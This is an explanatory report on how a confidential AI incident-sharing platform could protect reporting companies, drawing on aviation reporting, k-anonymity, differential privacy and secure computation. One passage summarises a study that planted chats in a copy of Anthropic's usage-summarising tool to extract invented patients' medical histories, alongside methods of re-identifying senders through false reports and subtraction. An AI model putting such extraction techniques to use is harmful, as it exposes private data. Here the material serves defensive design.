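On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to this crash. The airline that had the near miss was in much the same position as Company A, which knows about a fault that its competitors may share.

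Pilots report to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), their regulator. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes most of the steps a report goes through.

1. The pilot sends NASA a form, usually online. The top part, the identity strip, holds the pilot's name and contact details, and the pilot describes the event below it.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid, they send a de-identified alert to whoever can correct it.
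3. NASA combines reports about the same event and chooses which ones to analyse fully. An analyst may telephone the pilot to clear up a detail and add the answer to the record.
4. The analyst removes everything that could directly or indirectly identify the pilot. NASA (2021) includes company names among the details it takes out.
5. NASA stamps the identity strip with the date, returns it to the pilot and keeps no copy.
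6. After a final check, the coded record enters a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

The report is therefore confidential while NASA has the strip, and during that time NASA can ask the pilot questions. After that the report is anonymous, and NASA can find it only by a number that doesn't lead back to the pilot, so a researcher who thinks of a question a year later can't ask it.

An AI exchange has reasons to keep the sender's name for longer, such as finding out whether Company A's repair worked at all forty hospitals. The receiving body could store the name in a separate encrypted file and delete it later, perhaps 90 days after the last hospital installs the repair. The deletion date should be set in advance, because deleting a name after a court has asked for it could be illegal.

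Confidentiality does not cover reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names still on them. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) commits the agency not to ask for any other reports or use them in enforcement. It also says that nobody has breached confidentiality since NASA took over. That record is impressive, but it comes from an agency that wants pilots to trust the system, and it may not include cases where a reader correctly guessed a name from a published account.

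The returned strip also gives the pilot proof of having reported. If the FAA learns of the same mistake from another source, it can still investigate and record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and didn't show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
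- The pilot can prove that he or she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the day when he or she noticed it or should have noticed it.

This waiver gives pilots a reason to report quickly even when they expect the FAA to find out anyway. Company A would have trouble meeting similar conditions. It noticed the wrong messages only after 19 days. A regulator could argue that its engineer's memo should have made it notice sooner, so the ten days might have run out before anyone at the company started writing a report.

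NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, up from about 400 when the system was new, and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts.

Most ASRS reports no longer come directly from the person who wrote them. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 request to renew the government's approval for collecting the reports, NASA expected up to 126,000 a year, with airlines forwarding 107,100 of them, or about 85%. Airlines collect safety reports from their own staff, and *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, a NASA paper, describes company programmes in which the FAA gives pilots limited immunity under an agreement with the airline and the pilots' union. When a report comes through an employer, NASA mainly protects the writer by hiding their identity from the regulator and the public.

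NASA pays a contractor about $3 million a year to process the reports, or roughly $24 each. An AI exchange would receive far fewer reports, but each might take an analyst several days because an agent's log is much longer than a pilot's account.

ASRS reports come from individuals, whereas Company A would report as a company. On 28 October 2026 the FAA published an order that strengthens the protection for safety information from organisations. The order generally exempts what they volunteer to the US Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of government and industry, from public-records requests. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*, notes that the order excludes information about possible crimes, falsification and reckless conduct, and lets the FAA release de-identified or aggregated information. An important difference from ASRS is that the regulator takes part in the exchange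 with the US Aviation Safety Team.

### Compulsory reports in Europe

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) makes many aviation reports compulsory. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and several other groups have 72 hours to report events that may pose a significant risk, normally to their employer. The employer then has another 72 hours to inform the authority. A voluntary scheme covers everything else. Switzerland's aviation office, FOCA, processed 14,972 incident reports in 2025.

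A duty to report could easily make people write as little as possible. To prevent this, the regulation restricts how anyone may use the reports. Their only purpose is to prevent accidents, and authorities and employers may not use them to assign blame. Subject to national criminal law, governments don't prosecute unintentional breaches that they learn about only through a report. Employers may not punish staff who make a report or are mentioned in one. Poralla (2026), in *Introduction to Occurrence Reporting*, summarises this "just culture" as not punishing honest mistakes but holding people accountable for gross negligence and intentional acts.

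Pustozerova and colleagues cite the regulation as evidence that reporting can be mandatory without the reporter being punished, and suggest something similar for the EU's AI Act. The regulation is good evidence of this for individuals but weaker evidence for companies, because it mainly protects staff from their employers and the state. Victims can still sue under national law, and authorities can still order an airline to make changes.

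The regulation also has two levels of de-identification. Reports in the national databases are "disidentified", meaning they contain no names or addresses of people. They must still include the airline's name, the aircraft's registration, the date and a narrative, so an airline could probably identify the crew from its roster. "Anonymisation" also removes the names of organisations and any detail from which a reader could infer who was involved.

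In European aviation, the version of an incident report that readers get depends on who they are. Authorities put their reports into a central European repository within 30 days, according to *What is the reporting flow implied by the Regulation?* from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. Aviation regulators and accident investigators have full online access. Manufacturers, airlines and researchers have to apply for information. If it concerns other companies' operations, they normally receive totals or anonymised reports. To get more, they must justify the request in detail, and they may use the information only for the purpose they gave.

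Under the weaker standard, Company A's report would omit the names of the engineer and the patients but still name Company A and the hospital. An AI law that provides for "de-identified" reports should therefore specify whether it protects companies as well as people.

### How eight companies become one

A direct identifier, such as Company A's name, "Scheduler 4.2" or a company e-mail address in the activity log, is enough by itself to identify one company. An indirect identifier, such as a sector or a date, fits several companies but can single one out when a reader combines it with other details.

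In the 1990s, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that she could identify a patient in hospital records that a Massachusetts agency had released without names. She bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge and looked for the state's governor. Six voters shared his date of birth, three were men, and only one lived in his postcode area. She could then pick out his medical record.

Sweeney later proposed a standard called k-anonymity. A table of records is k-anonymous if each record has the same indirect identifiers as at least k − 1 others. For a report about a company, the receiving body can instead count the possible senders, which are the developers that fit every detail in the report. These developers form the report's anonymity set, and k is the size of that set.

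Suppose a draft of Company A's report describes an agent with lasting memory at a hospital and gives the week of the fault. Five of the eight developers sell agents with lasting memory, and two of those five have hospital clients. One of those two had a problem with outgoing e-mail on its public status page that week.

| Detail that the reader learns | Developers that still fit |
|---|---|
| The sender belongs to the platform | 8 |
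| The agent has lasting memory | 5 |
| The client is a hospital | 2 |
| The week matches a publicly known fault | 1 |

None of these details includes Company A's name, but together they fit no other developer. The receiving body can make the description fit more developers by changing "hospital" to "regulated sector" and removing the week. Two more of the five developers sell to banks and insurers, so the description would then fit four.

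When four developers fit a report, a reader's best guess has a one-in-four chance of being right only if all four are equally likely. Suppose they run 50%, 25%, 15% and 10% of the deployments, and every deployment is equally likely to fail. A reader who always names the largest developer will be right half the time, the same as if only two equally likely developers fitted. The risk is also unequal, because this reader will identify the largest developer every time it reports and will never identify the other three.

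A member of the platform can do better than an outsider, because it knows which reports it sent itself.

| Reader | Candidates left | Chance that the best guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 4 | 50% |
| Developer with 50% of deployments | 3 | 25 ÷ 50 = 50% |
| Developer with 25% | 3 | 50 ÷ 75 = 67% |
| Developer with 15% | 3 | 50 ÷ 85 = 59% |
| Developer with 10% | 3 | 50 ÷ 90 = 56% |

If a report could have come from any of four members, and two of them truthfully tell each other that they didn't send it, they know it came from one of the other two. Readers will also know things that the calculation leaves out, such as which developer has a reputation for careless testing. Blurring identities also spreads suspicion to companies that did nothing wrong. A hospital that knows only that one of four suppliers ignored an engineer's warning may avoid all four.

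NASA can remove the names and a few details from an aviation report and still publish much of the story, because many people send it reports. In February 2026 alone, it received 4,695 reports from airline and air taxi pilots, and 233 from dispatchers, the smallest group it lists. A reader who knows that a dispatcher reported something that month still has 233 reports to choose from. The Frontier Model Forum has six members and Company A's platform has eight, so an AI exchange that did the same would often reveal the sender.

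Admitting more members helps only if they resemble the existing ones. Adding twenty developers whose chatbots have no lasting memory would still leave only four possible sources for this report. Waiting may help more, because if another developer reports a similar memory fault two months later, the receiving body can combine the two reports into one account, much as NASA combines several reports of one event, and omit details specific to either company.

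### Clues in the writing, the model and the news

Counting candidates only works for details that someone has thought to list. Readers can also recognise a company by the way it writes. In 2012, Narayanan and colleagues tried to match anonymous blog posts with their writers among 100,000 candidates and picked the right one about 20% of the time. A company's report is harder to match because several people write it and lawyers edit it, but the reader has only eight candidates to consider, and each publishes manuals and safety documents for comparison. In-house vocabulary is probably the biggest risk. If only Company A calls saved contact details "address cards", that phrase identifies the company. An analyst at the receiving body should therefore write the released account from scratch instead of editing the company's text.

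AI models have recognisable styles too. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a program to tell which of five well-known chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, and it still did well after another model had reworded or summarised the texts. A few quoted messages from Company A's agent could therefore show which underlying model it uses. If several developers build on that model, this would not identify the company, but it could rule out developers that use other models. It is safer for the analyst to describe each step in plain words, such as "the agent saved an address and used it for someone else", without quoting the agent's output.

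The lesson can also identify the company. Until Company A repairs the memory fault, a competitor with a customer account could run the members' test for it on all eight products and see which one fails. The membership contract can forbid this, although a breach would be hard to detect. The platform should accept the risk, because without the test the other developers might leave the same fault in their products.

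News coverage can help readers work out which organisation a report describes after the report is out. Any of the 212 patients could show a journalist the hospital's letter about the breach. If a newspaper then names the hospital and its software supplier, readers can match the story with a report about an agent that mixed up the contact details of 100 to 500 people in the first half of 2026. The receiving body can't take the report back by then, so when it decides what to release, it should treat everything in the patients' letters as if it were already public.

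### Fixed categories instead of free text

Pustozerova and colleagues recommend leaving narrative text out of standard reports. The company would instead choose from fixed categories, each broad enough to contain a sufficient number of reports. Their example is VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, which the American telecoms company Verizon developed to study data breaches.

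VERIS breaks an incident down into who acted, what they did, what kind of equipment or data they affected, and whether this harmed its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Under each heading, the person recording the incident picks from a list. Company A's case would count as an error of the type "misdelivery" that exposed medical data. The platform would have to leave out VERIS's fields for free-text notes and for identifying the victim. It would also need to add categories for the parts of an AI agent, since VERIS grew out of ordinary data breaches. Company A's (invented) wording might then change as follows.

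| Subject | Company A's wording | Fixed category |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "Scheduler sent 212 patients' reminders to other people" | Error: message to the wrong recipient |
| Faulty part | "The address card kept the previous patient's e-mail" | Agent memory |
| Mechanism | "Contact details carried over between bookings" | Data from one task reused in another |
| Discovery | "A ward clerk rang our help desk on day 19" | A person noticed, not an alarm |
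| Data exposed | "Clinic and appointment time" | Sensitive personal data |

The right-hand column leaves out house style, product names and quotations from the agent. It would also let analysts count similar cases without interpreting every company's prose.

Categories don't guarantee anonymity, however. Six questions with five answers each allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. If the exchange receives 40 reports a year, hardly any two will match, and a reader may know that only one developer's product could have produced a particular combination. With two answers to each question there are only 64 combinations, but analysts can no longer tell a memory fault from many other kinds. Categories have to be fine enough to capture the differences that matter but coarse enough that a rare combination doesn't identify anyone, a trade-off that Pustozerova and colleagues also describe.

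Aviation incident reports combine categories with narrative. EASA's *European Coordination Centre for Accident and Incident Reporting Systems (ECCAIRS) 2* describes a shared platform with a common set of categories, which lets authorities in different countries compare their data. The EU regulation also requires a narrative in every report, because no list can anticipate every way something can go wrong. Narratives matter even more for AI agents, whose failures are newer and less familiar.

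Company A's platform could reasonably send members the coded record with a few sentences written by the receiving body's analyst. Only the receiving body and the vetted investigators would see the company's own narrative. If many similar cases are filed under "other", the platform can add a category for them.

### Testing a report before release

An analyst who has spent days on a report may no longer notice which details reveal an identity. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, recommends testing whether a "motivated intruder" could identify people in supposedly anonymous data. The intruder is competent and can use public sources but has no specialist knowledge. An AI incident exchange needs a better-informed tester because its most likely readers are competitors. The test could work as follows.

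1. The analyst lists the likely readers, such as other members, customers, journalists and former employees, and notes what each already knows.
2. The analyst removes the direct identifiers and marks every remaining detail that rules out a developer.
3. The analyst counts the developers that fit all the details together. The count includes clues from earlier reports and from other versions of the same report, and it is made from the viewpoint of a member that can rule itself out.
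4. Using each developer's share of deployments, the analyst estimates how often a reader's best guess would be right.
5. A colleague who has not seen the original reads the new account, looking for in-house vocabulary and text from the model.
6. At least three informed outsiders try to name the company. They could include a former product manager, a consultant who advises hospitals on software and an independent security tester, all bound by a confidentiality agreement.
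7. Company A reads the account and the testers' comments, and points out any clues they missed.

The outsiders should guess once before they see the report, knowing only that one of the eight developers had an incident. Most will probably name the biggest developer. They then get a day with the report, a search engine and an AI model. At the end of the day they guess again, state how confident they are and write down their reasons. Without the first guess, the receiving body couldn't tell whether a correct answer came from the report or from the company's size.

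Any one of these results should stop publication:

- Fewer than four developers fit from the viewpoint of any member.
- Some reader's best guess would be right more than half the time.
- A tester names the right company and supports the answer with a clue from the report or from public information.

One supported identification should be enough even if the other testers fail, because a real reader who finds the clue can tell everyone else. The other two limits are matters of judgement. Half is a natural limit because above it the suspicion is more likely to be right than wrong, but a cautious platform could choose one third.

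The version with "regulated sector" fails this test. Four developers fit it, but a member among the four can rule itself out, which leaves three candidates, and the developer with 25% of the deployments would guess correctly 67% of the time. If the receiving body leaves out the sector, as in the members' version described earlier, all five developers with lasting memory fit. If the fifth has as many deployments as the largest of the other four, every member would have at least four candidates and at most a 50% chance of guessing correctly. The report would then narrowly pass, provided that no tester found another clue.

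A failed attempt by the testers is weaker evidence than a successful one. If three testers each have a 40% chance of finding a clue in the report, all three will miss it about 22% of the time (0.6³). With six testers this falls to about 5%, but each additional tester is another person who has read the report and might talk about it.

When a report fails, the receiving body can blur more details, wait for a similar case to combine it with, or restrict the report to vetted investigators. If people could be seriously hurt in the meantime, the platform should send the warning without waiting, even if readers are likely to recognise Company A. It should tell the company first.

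## Publishing totals without exposing a single company

Some reports will fail that test however vague an analyst makes them. The receiving body can still count them and publish only the count. Even a line such as "members reported 24 incidents", which names no company and describes no event, could expose a company, because readers can compare it with last month's line, with other tables and with what they know about their own reports.

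### What subtraction reveals

Suppose the eight developers have filed 24 reports, and the platform keeps a running total on its website. A ninth developer joins and hands over its past reports, and the total rises to 31. Anyone who saw both totals can work out that the newcomer reported seven incidents. Statisticians call this differencing. It also works on two tables published on the same day. If one table covers all members and the other leaves out those that serve hospitals, subtracting the second from the first gives the figures for the hospital suppliers.

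Members can also subtract their own reports from a published total. If only two of the eight developers serve hospitals, Company A can do this with a healthcare total to find its rival's exact number. Yearly totals by sector would be useful to hospitals, but a platform this small can't safely publish them. California's anonymised annual summary may have the same problem, because the state's law covers few developers.

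Each additional statistic gives readers another equation they can use to work out the underlying data. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that anyone with enough reasonably accurate statistics about a dataset can reconstruct part of it.

### Hiding small numbers, and how false reports defeat it

The usual first defence is small-cell suppression, which means leaving out any number below a set minimum. For example, the platform might hide every cell with fewer than five reports.

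| Type of failure | Reports received | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Message to the wrong recipient | 12 | 12 |
| Action that nobody authorised | 9 | 9 |
| Data from one task reused in another | 3 | Hidden |
| Total | 24 | 24 |

If a table shows a total of 24 and hides one of its three cells, a reader who sees 12 and 9 in the other two can work out that the hidden number is 3. The platform therefore has to hide a second cell or the total as well. Even then, a competitor can get round this protection by filing false reports.

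Company B suspects that Company A has had a memory fault, and it knows that no other member has reported one. It files four false reports of that type. The cell then reaches five and appears in the table if Company A has filed one report, but stays at four and remains hidden if Company A has filed none, so Company B learns which is true. If several other companies have filed reports, Company B can subtract its four false reports from the published number to learn how many are genuine.

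Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even when only aggregates are published, someone who knows the release rules can craft reports that expose details of a competitor's incident. They call this a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many contributors, and leave the defence to future research. The method has worked on a related system, Anthropic's tool for summarising how people use its models. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) planted chats in a local copy of the tool, always one fewer than the smallest group it would report, and extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the invented patients' chats they targeted.

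Several defences are available to an incident platform, and they work best together.

The receiving body should include a report in published totals only if it knows which organisation sent it, so that nobody can add reports from invented companies. This excludes anonymous reports from the totals, but the receiving body can still read them and act on them. Verification doesn't stop a genuine member from lying, so the receiving body also needs to ask for evidence, such as part of a log, and to expel members that invent incidents.

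The publishing threshold can count companies instead of reports. If a cell appears only when at least five different companies have contributed to it, Company B's four invented reports count as one company. Company B would need three other companies to collude with it to carry out the same attack.

Delaying publication to a fixed date once a year gives an attacker one total a year instead of one a month. It also gives the receiving body time to find and remove false reports. Delay weakens differencing too. If the total rises from 24 to 31 over a year in which all the older members also filed new reports, the newcomer's share of the rise is no longer obvious. But delay doesn't protect a company from rivals who are willing to wait, and a healthcare total from two suppliers reveals as much after a year as it would have at first.

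If totals are published only when they reach a minimum count, keeping that minimum secret would help very little. An attacker who doesn't know whether it is five or ten can file twenty false reports and subtract twenty from the published total.

### Adding noise to a total

Suppression and delay block particular attacks. Differential privacy instead limits what a reader can learn from a published figure, whatever else the reader knows. NIST (2023) explains the idea in a draft guide, whose final version is *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). The chance of any published result should be about the same whether or not a given contributor took part. A number called epsilon (ε) sets how close "about the same" has to be. For any two datasets that differ only in one contributor's data, and for any set of possible results S,

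Pr[result in S, with the contributor] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result in S, without the contributor]

and the same must hold with the two sides exchanged.

Suppose a journalist thinks there is a 50% chance that Company A reported any incidents. At ε = 1, seeing the published figure can raise that to at most 73%, since e^ε is about 2.7 and 2.7 ÷ (2.7 + 1) = 0.73. At ε = 5 the limit would be over 99%, which is almost no protection. According to NIST's draft, the current consensus is that values up to 1 give strong protection in most cases, though many real systems have used values between 1 and 20.

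The most common way to meet the definition for a count is the Laplace mechanism. The receiving body calculates the true total and adds a random number drawn from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off symmetrically on both sides. The width of the distribution depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that one contributor can change the true total.

1. Call the sensitivity Δ and set the scale of the noise to b = Δ ÷ ε.
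2. The probability density of a noise value x is then proportional to e^(−|x| ÷ b).
3. Removing one contributor moves the centre of this curve by at most Δ.
4. A shift of Δ changes the height of the curve at any point by a factor of at most e^(Δ ÷ b), which equals e^ε, as the definition requires.

The standard deviation of the noise, a measure of its typical size, is √2 × b. NIST's *Counting Queries* explains that the sensitivity is always 1 for a count in which each person appears once. An incident platform has to decide whether to hide a single report or everything one company has filed.

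| What the noise hides | Sensitivity | ε for each table | Standard deviation | Against 24 reports from 8 developers | Against 1,000 reports from 200 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 6% | 0.1% |
| A company that may file up to 20 | 20 | 1 | 28 | 118% | 2.8% |
| The same company, across ten tables | 20 | 0.1 | 283 | Nearly 12 times the total | 28% |

The first row protects individual reports rather than the companies that file them, though its low noise is tempting for a small platform. Noise of about 1.4 can hide whether Company A filed six reports or seven, but not the arrival of a newcomer that takes the total from 24 to 31. NIST gives the example of a coffee stand that sold 632 lattes, 610 of them to one customer. Even if any single purchase were hidden, it would still be obvious that somebody bought hundreds.

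Hiding a company's entire contribution requires noise with a standard deviation of 28, which is larger than a total of 24. The published figure would be negative about 15% of the time. If 200 companies filed 1,000 reports between them, the same standard deviation would be under 3% of the total, and readers could still see whether incidents had risen by a fifth.

The last row of the table comes from splitting a privacy budget across several publications. Each publication weakens the protection, and the values of ε add up. If the platform wants ten separate tables of the same reports and a combined ε of 1, each table gets 0.1 and needs ten times as much noise as it would with the whole budget. Dividing a single table into more cells also makes the noise larger relative to each count, because every cell needs noise of about 28. If the 1,000 reports are spread over 20 sectors, the average cell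 is 50, and the noise is more than half of that.

A platform can reduce the noise by lowering the cap. Counting at most three reports from each company would cut the standard deviation from 28 to about 4, but a company with seven incidents would add only three to the total. For some purposes it is better to count companies instead of reports. The question "How many members had at least one memory fault?" has a sensitivity of 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 is enough to hide a company's whole answer. The result is almost exact with 200 members, but with only eight, a published count of five could easily mean a true count of three or seven.

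Differential privacy also limits what the false-report attack can reveal. Even if Company B filed four false reports and knew every other member's true number, it could not learn more about Company A than ε allows. The false reports would still distort the total, so verification remains necessary.

With a cap of 20 reports a year, the guarantee covers only one year at a time. After five annual totals at ε = 1, the combined ε for a company that contributed every year is 5, and a consistently bad record could begin to show. If another source, such as a regulator, publishes the exact count of the same incidents, the platform's noise no longer hides that count. There is also less research on protecting whole organisations than on protecting individuals. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (Kotevska, Jha and colleagues, 2026) lists institution-level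 guarantees as one of six research priorities.

Noise can also hide rare events. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that if a platform uses fixed categories, such as those of VERIS, unusual combinations of categories can be lost in the noise, and a new kind of failure is often an unusual combination.

### Adding up numbers that nobody can see

The receiving body still sees every company's true number when it uses suppression, delay or noise. Some companies may not accept that, since a break-in or court order could expose the numbers. Secure computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another or to anyone else.

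One method is secret sharing. Suppose three companies had 4, 7 and 1 incidents and want to know only the total. They add modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, so 104 becomes 4. Each company splits its number into three shares. It picks the first two at random and chooses the third so that all three add up to its number. The company with 4 incidents picks 31 and 58, which add up to 89, so its third share is 15, which brings the sum to 104. Each company then sends one share to each of three servers.

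| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with 4 incidents | 31 | 58 | 15 | 4 |
| Company with 7 incidents | 20 | 46 | 41 | 7 |
| Company with 1 incident | 77 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Server's total | 28 | 16 | 68 | 12 |

Each server adds up the shares it received and publishes only the total. The three totals, 28, 16 and 68, add up to 112. Dropping the hundreds digit leaves 12, the correct number of incidents.

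Server 1 sees 31 from the first company, a random number that would fit any count from 0 to 99. If servers 1 and 2 combined their shares, 31 and 58, they would still learn nothing about the count, because the missing share could be anything. *Private Vulnerability Testing for User Oversharing* (Boyd, Sastry and colleagues, 2026) describes this as perfect security against anyone who holds all the shares but one. All three servers together could recover every company's count, so the platform needs operators that are unlikely to conspire. The paper uses two servers and suggests two competing companies or two civil-liberties charities as operators. The modulus must also be larger than any possible total, because with a modulus of 100, 112 incidents would come out as 12.

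Secret sharing hides each company's count but not the total. The company with 4 incidents can subtract them from the total of 12 and learn that the other two had 8 between them. If it and the company with 7 then tell each other their counts, both learn that the third had 1. Running the calculation before and after a new member joins would reveal the newcomer's seven reports, just as a running total on a website would. Boyd and colleagues faced this problem in their own system, which reveals only whether a group of people is smaller than a set threshold. They don't let users choose the threshold, because someone could work out the group's exact size by trying one value after another. They also warn that a series of permitted answers can reveal more than any single answer.

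The method also cannot detect a false input. If the company with 7 incidents enters 0, its shares look as random as before, and the servers publish a total of 5. Some systems can check that an entry lies within a permitted range, such as 0 to 20, without revealing it, but 0 would pass that check. *Reduce to the Max* (2011), which proposes a simple form of secure addition for data such as security incident records, assumes that no participant supplies incorrect data. That assumption is risky on an incident platform, because a company that has had many incidents has a reason to underreport them. Secure computation also removes the best defence against false reports, which is a receiving body that can read them and ask questions.

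### Trials with real incident data

The best-documented trials of secure computation on incidents come from cybersecurity. Researchers at MIT built a platform called SCRAM, short for Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, *SCRAM*, 2020). According to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*, companies had often refused to pool figures on their losses through a trusted third party because the figures could be leaked or stolen.

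SCRAM uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add numbers without decrypting them. Each company fills in and encrypts its own copy of the same spreadsheet. The platform adds the matching cells from all the companies, and every participant has to help decrypt the result. The spreadsheet includes a cell for each range of losses. A company enters 1 for the range its loss falls in and 0 for the others, so the sums show how many losses fell in each range.

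| Trial | Participants | What they pooled | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 2020 | 6 firms | Security measures, incidents and losses | Three kinds of security failure had each cost the group more than $1 million |
| Towns and cities, published 2024 | 83 municipalities | Security measures, incidents, failed measures and losses | Benchmarks, incident rates, forecasts of annual losses, and a ranking of security measures by how often they failed and at what cost |
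| One industry, incidents from January 2021 to June 2023 | 25 firms with combined revenue of over $23 billion | Maturity of 22 security measures, incidents costing over $5,000, and losses | Four incidents at three firms, with losses of $580,000 |

The first trial ranked security failures by how much they had cost a group of companies, information that security managers had lacked. MIT News reported that failures to prevent malware attacks were among the three most expensive. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) describes the system as a simple prototype in which people typed in the data by hand on computers cut off from any network. It could only count and add, and it relied on a central body to combine the keys and the data. One firm had entered its figures in the wrong format.

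The second trial shows that the method can work with many more participants. *Municipal cyber risk modeling using cryptographic computing to inform cyber policymaking* (Baral, Reynolds and colleagues, 2024) used the pooled figures to suggest where governments should start, for example with security education and the municipalities with the weakest defences.

The trial with 25 firms is the most instructive for an AI platform because so few had anything to report. In *Mind the Gap*, Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues calculated a rate of 0.064 incidents per firm per year and an average loss of $145,000. To model how losses depend on a firm's defences, they also needed individual losses. The encryption was supposed to hide these, so they estimated an individual loss from the totals.

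They knew that one firm had lost between $5,000 and $50,000 and that two had each lost between $50,000 and $500,000. They subtracted $50,000 for the smallest loss and at least $50,000 for the middle one from the total of $580,000. This left at most $480,000 for the largest, which they estimated at $450,000.

A participant could infer more. Suppose one of the two firms with larger losses had lost $200,000. It could subtract its own loss and the range for the smallest firm from the total, and conclude that the other firm had lost between $330,000 and $375,000, even if the encryption had worked perfectly. Reynolds and colleagues took the sensible precaution of withholding the industry group's name because the results were sensitive, but this doesn't stop the firms from inferring one another's losses.

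The trial also shows how hiding the inputs reduces accuracy. The software checked each file before upload, but the researchers could not inspect the entries for mistakes. They assumed how well protected each firm was, then fitted their model to three data points. A forecast for a poorly defended firm therefore depends as much on those assumptions as on the pooled data.

Magrefty's thesis at the same university, *Advancing SCRAM* (2024), confirmed that the leak was a general problem. Magrefty wrote the published totals as a set of equations and inequalities and showed that a standard solving method could extract sensitive facts about individual participants. Magrefty found existing privacy methods inadequate for such small datasets and proposed two alternatives. One groups similar values and publishes summaries of the groups. The other turns each number into yes-or-no questions and uses randomised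 response, in which each participant sometimes gives a random answer.

In the simplest form of randomised response, each company flips a coin before answering a question such as "Did you have more than five incidents?" On heads it tells the truth, and on tails it flips again and answers "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. A "yes" therefore doesn't prove that a company had more than five incidents, and companies don't have to trust anyone with their true answers. Analysts can still correct the total because they know how many answers the coins are likely to have changed. With 200 companies, the corrected total is typically off by about 12 companies, or 6% of the group. With eight, it is off by about 2.4, or 30%. Magrefty's version is designed to lose less information, but no method can get a precise total from eight companies while hiding every company's answer.

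As of December 2026, there appears to be no published trial of secure computation or differential privacy on AI incident reports. Gekker and colleagues list privacy-preserving ways to share incidents, including anonymisation and aggregation, among the projects someone should take on. The cybersecurity trials suggest that the cryptography would be the easier part. A platform for sharing AI incidents would first need members that count incidents in the same way, and enough of them that a published total wouldn't expose any one company.

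### A rule for choosing

The number of contributing companies matters most. With five reports per company, a cap of 20 and ε = 1, company-level noise falls below 10% of the total once about 57 companies contribute (57 × 5 = 285 reports, against noise of 28). Publishing ten tables to the same standard takes about 570 companies. A platform can round these figures into a rule and adjust it to its own reporting rates.

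| Contributors | Purpose | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Any number | To warn others about a specific fault | No total; send an alert |
| Fewer than 10 | To show the public how much members report | Delay: one broad range every two years, without a breakdown |
| Fewer than 10 | To let members compare themselves with the group | No publication; members alone receive the average, through secure computation if they won't trust the receiving body with their numbers |
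| 10 to 60 | To follow trends from year to year | Delay and suppression: one table a year, showing only cells with at least five companies |
| 60 to 600 | To publish reliable totals | Noise that hides a whole company, in one table with few cells |
| More than 600 | To publish detailed breakdowns | The same noise, with up to ten tables sharing one budget |

Secure computation appears in only one row, but it can be combined with any of the other methods. It controls who sees the inputs, while delay, suppression and noise limit what readers can learn from the output. A platform whose members distrust the receiving body may need both kinds of protection, and the servers can add the noise before anyone sees the total.

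In the row for 10 to 60 contributors, the receiving body should also hide a cell if one company filed more than half of its reports. Otherwise, the second-largest contributor could subtract its own reports from the total and closely estimate the largest contributor's count. Hiding cells gives no mathematical guarantee of confidentiality, so the receiving body also has to check each table against all the earlier ones.

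Company A's platform has eight members and falls under the second and third rows. The platform could fix its ranges in advance, such as 0 to 19, 20 to 49 and 50 to 99, and announce every second year which one applies. Totals of 24 and 31 would both appear as "20 to 49", so the newcomer's seven reports would not show. A total near the edge of a range could still reveal information. If one new member pushed the total from 48 to 55, readers would see the range change and might guess why. The receiving body should then leave the figure out until the next release.

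## What analysts lose under each protection

How much analysts lose under a protection depends on what they want to find out. For example, an announcement that members reported "20 to 49" incidents reveals little about any one company, but it doesn't give engineers enough detail to fix anything. Analysts may work for the receiving body, a regulator or another developer, and most of them want answers to the same five questions.

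| Question | Least information that can answer it | What the analyst can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Has this happened elsewhere? | The faulty software and its version, to find other users; the mechanism, to find the same fault in other products | The client's name |
| What caused it? | The agent's steps around the error, with its instructions, its memory and the replies from its tools | Patients' real names and most of the 19 days |
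| How common is it? | The number of separate incidents, the number of tasks, and the share of incidents that someone noticed and reported | Any account of what happened |
| Did the repair work? | Errors per task before and after the repair, counted in the same way | The developer's name, if a code links the two figures |
| Who knew? | The date of each warning, the role of the person who received it, and what that person decided | The names of staff |

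Company A's report could take four forms: the full report with all twelve fields, a de-identified narrative that the receiving body's analyst writes for other developers, a record containing only fixed categories, or a count, such as "24 incidents".

| Question | Full report | De-identified narrative | Fixed categories | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has this happened elsewhere? | Yes, in the same software or in similar products | Developers can test their own agents, but nobody can look for other users of Scheduler 4.2 | Similar cases turn up, but they may have different faults | No |
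| What caused it? | Usually, if the log is complete | The reader gets an explanation but can't check it | The faulty part, but not why it failed | No |
| How common is it? | No | No | No, only which types members report most | No, at best a minimum |
| Did the repair work? | Only with a later report | Only if a later account says that it concerns the same developer | Only with a code that links the two records | No, since a lower count may mean less reporting |
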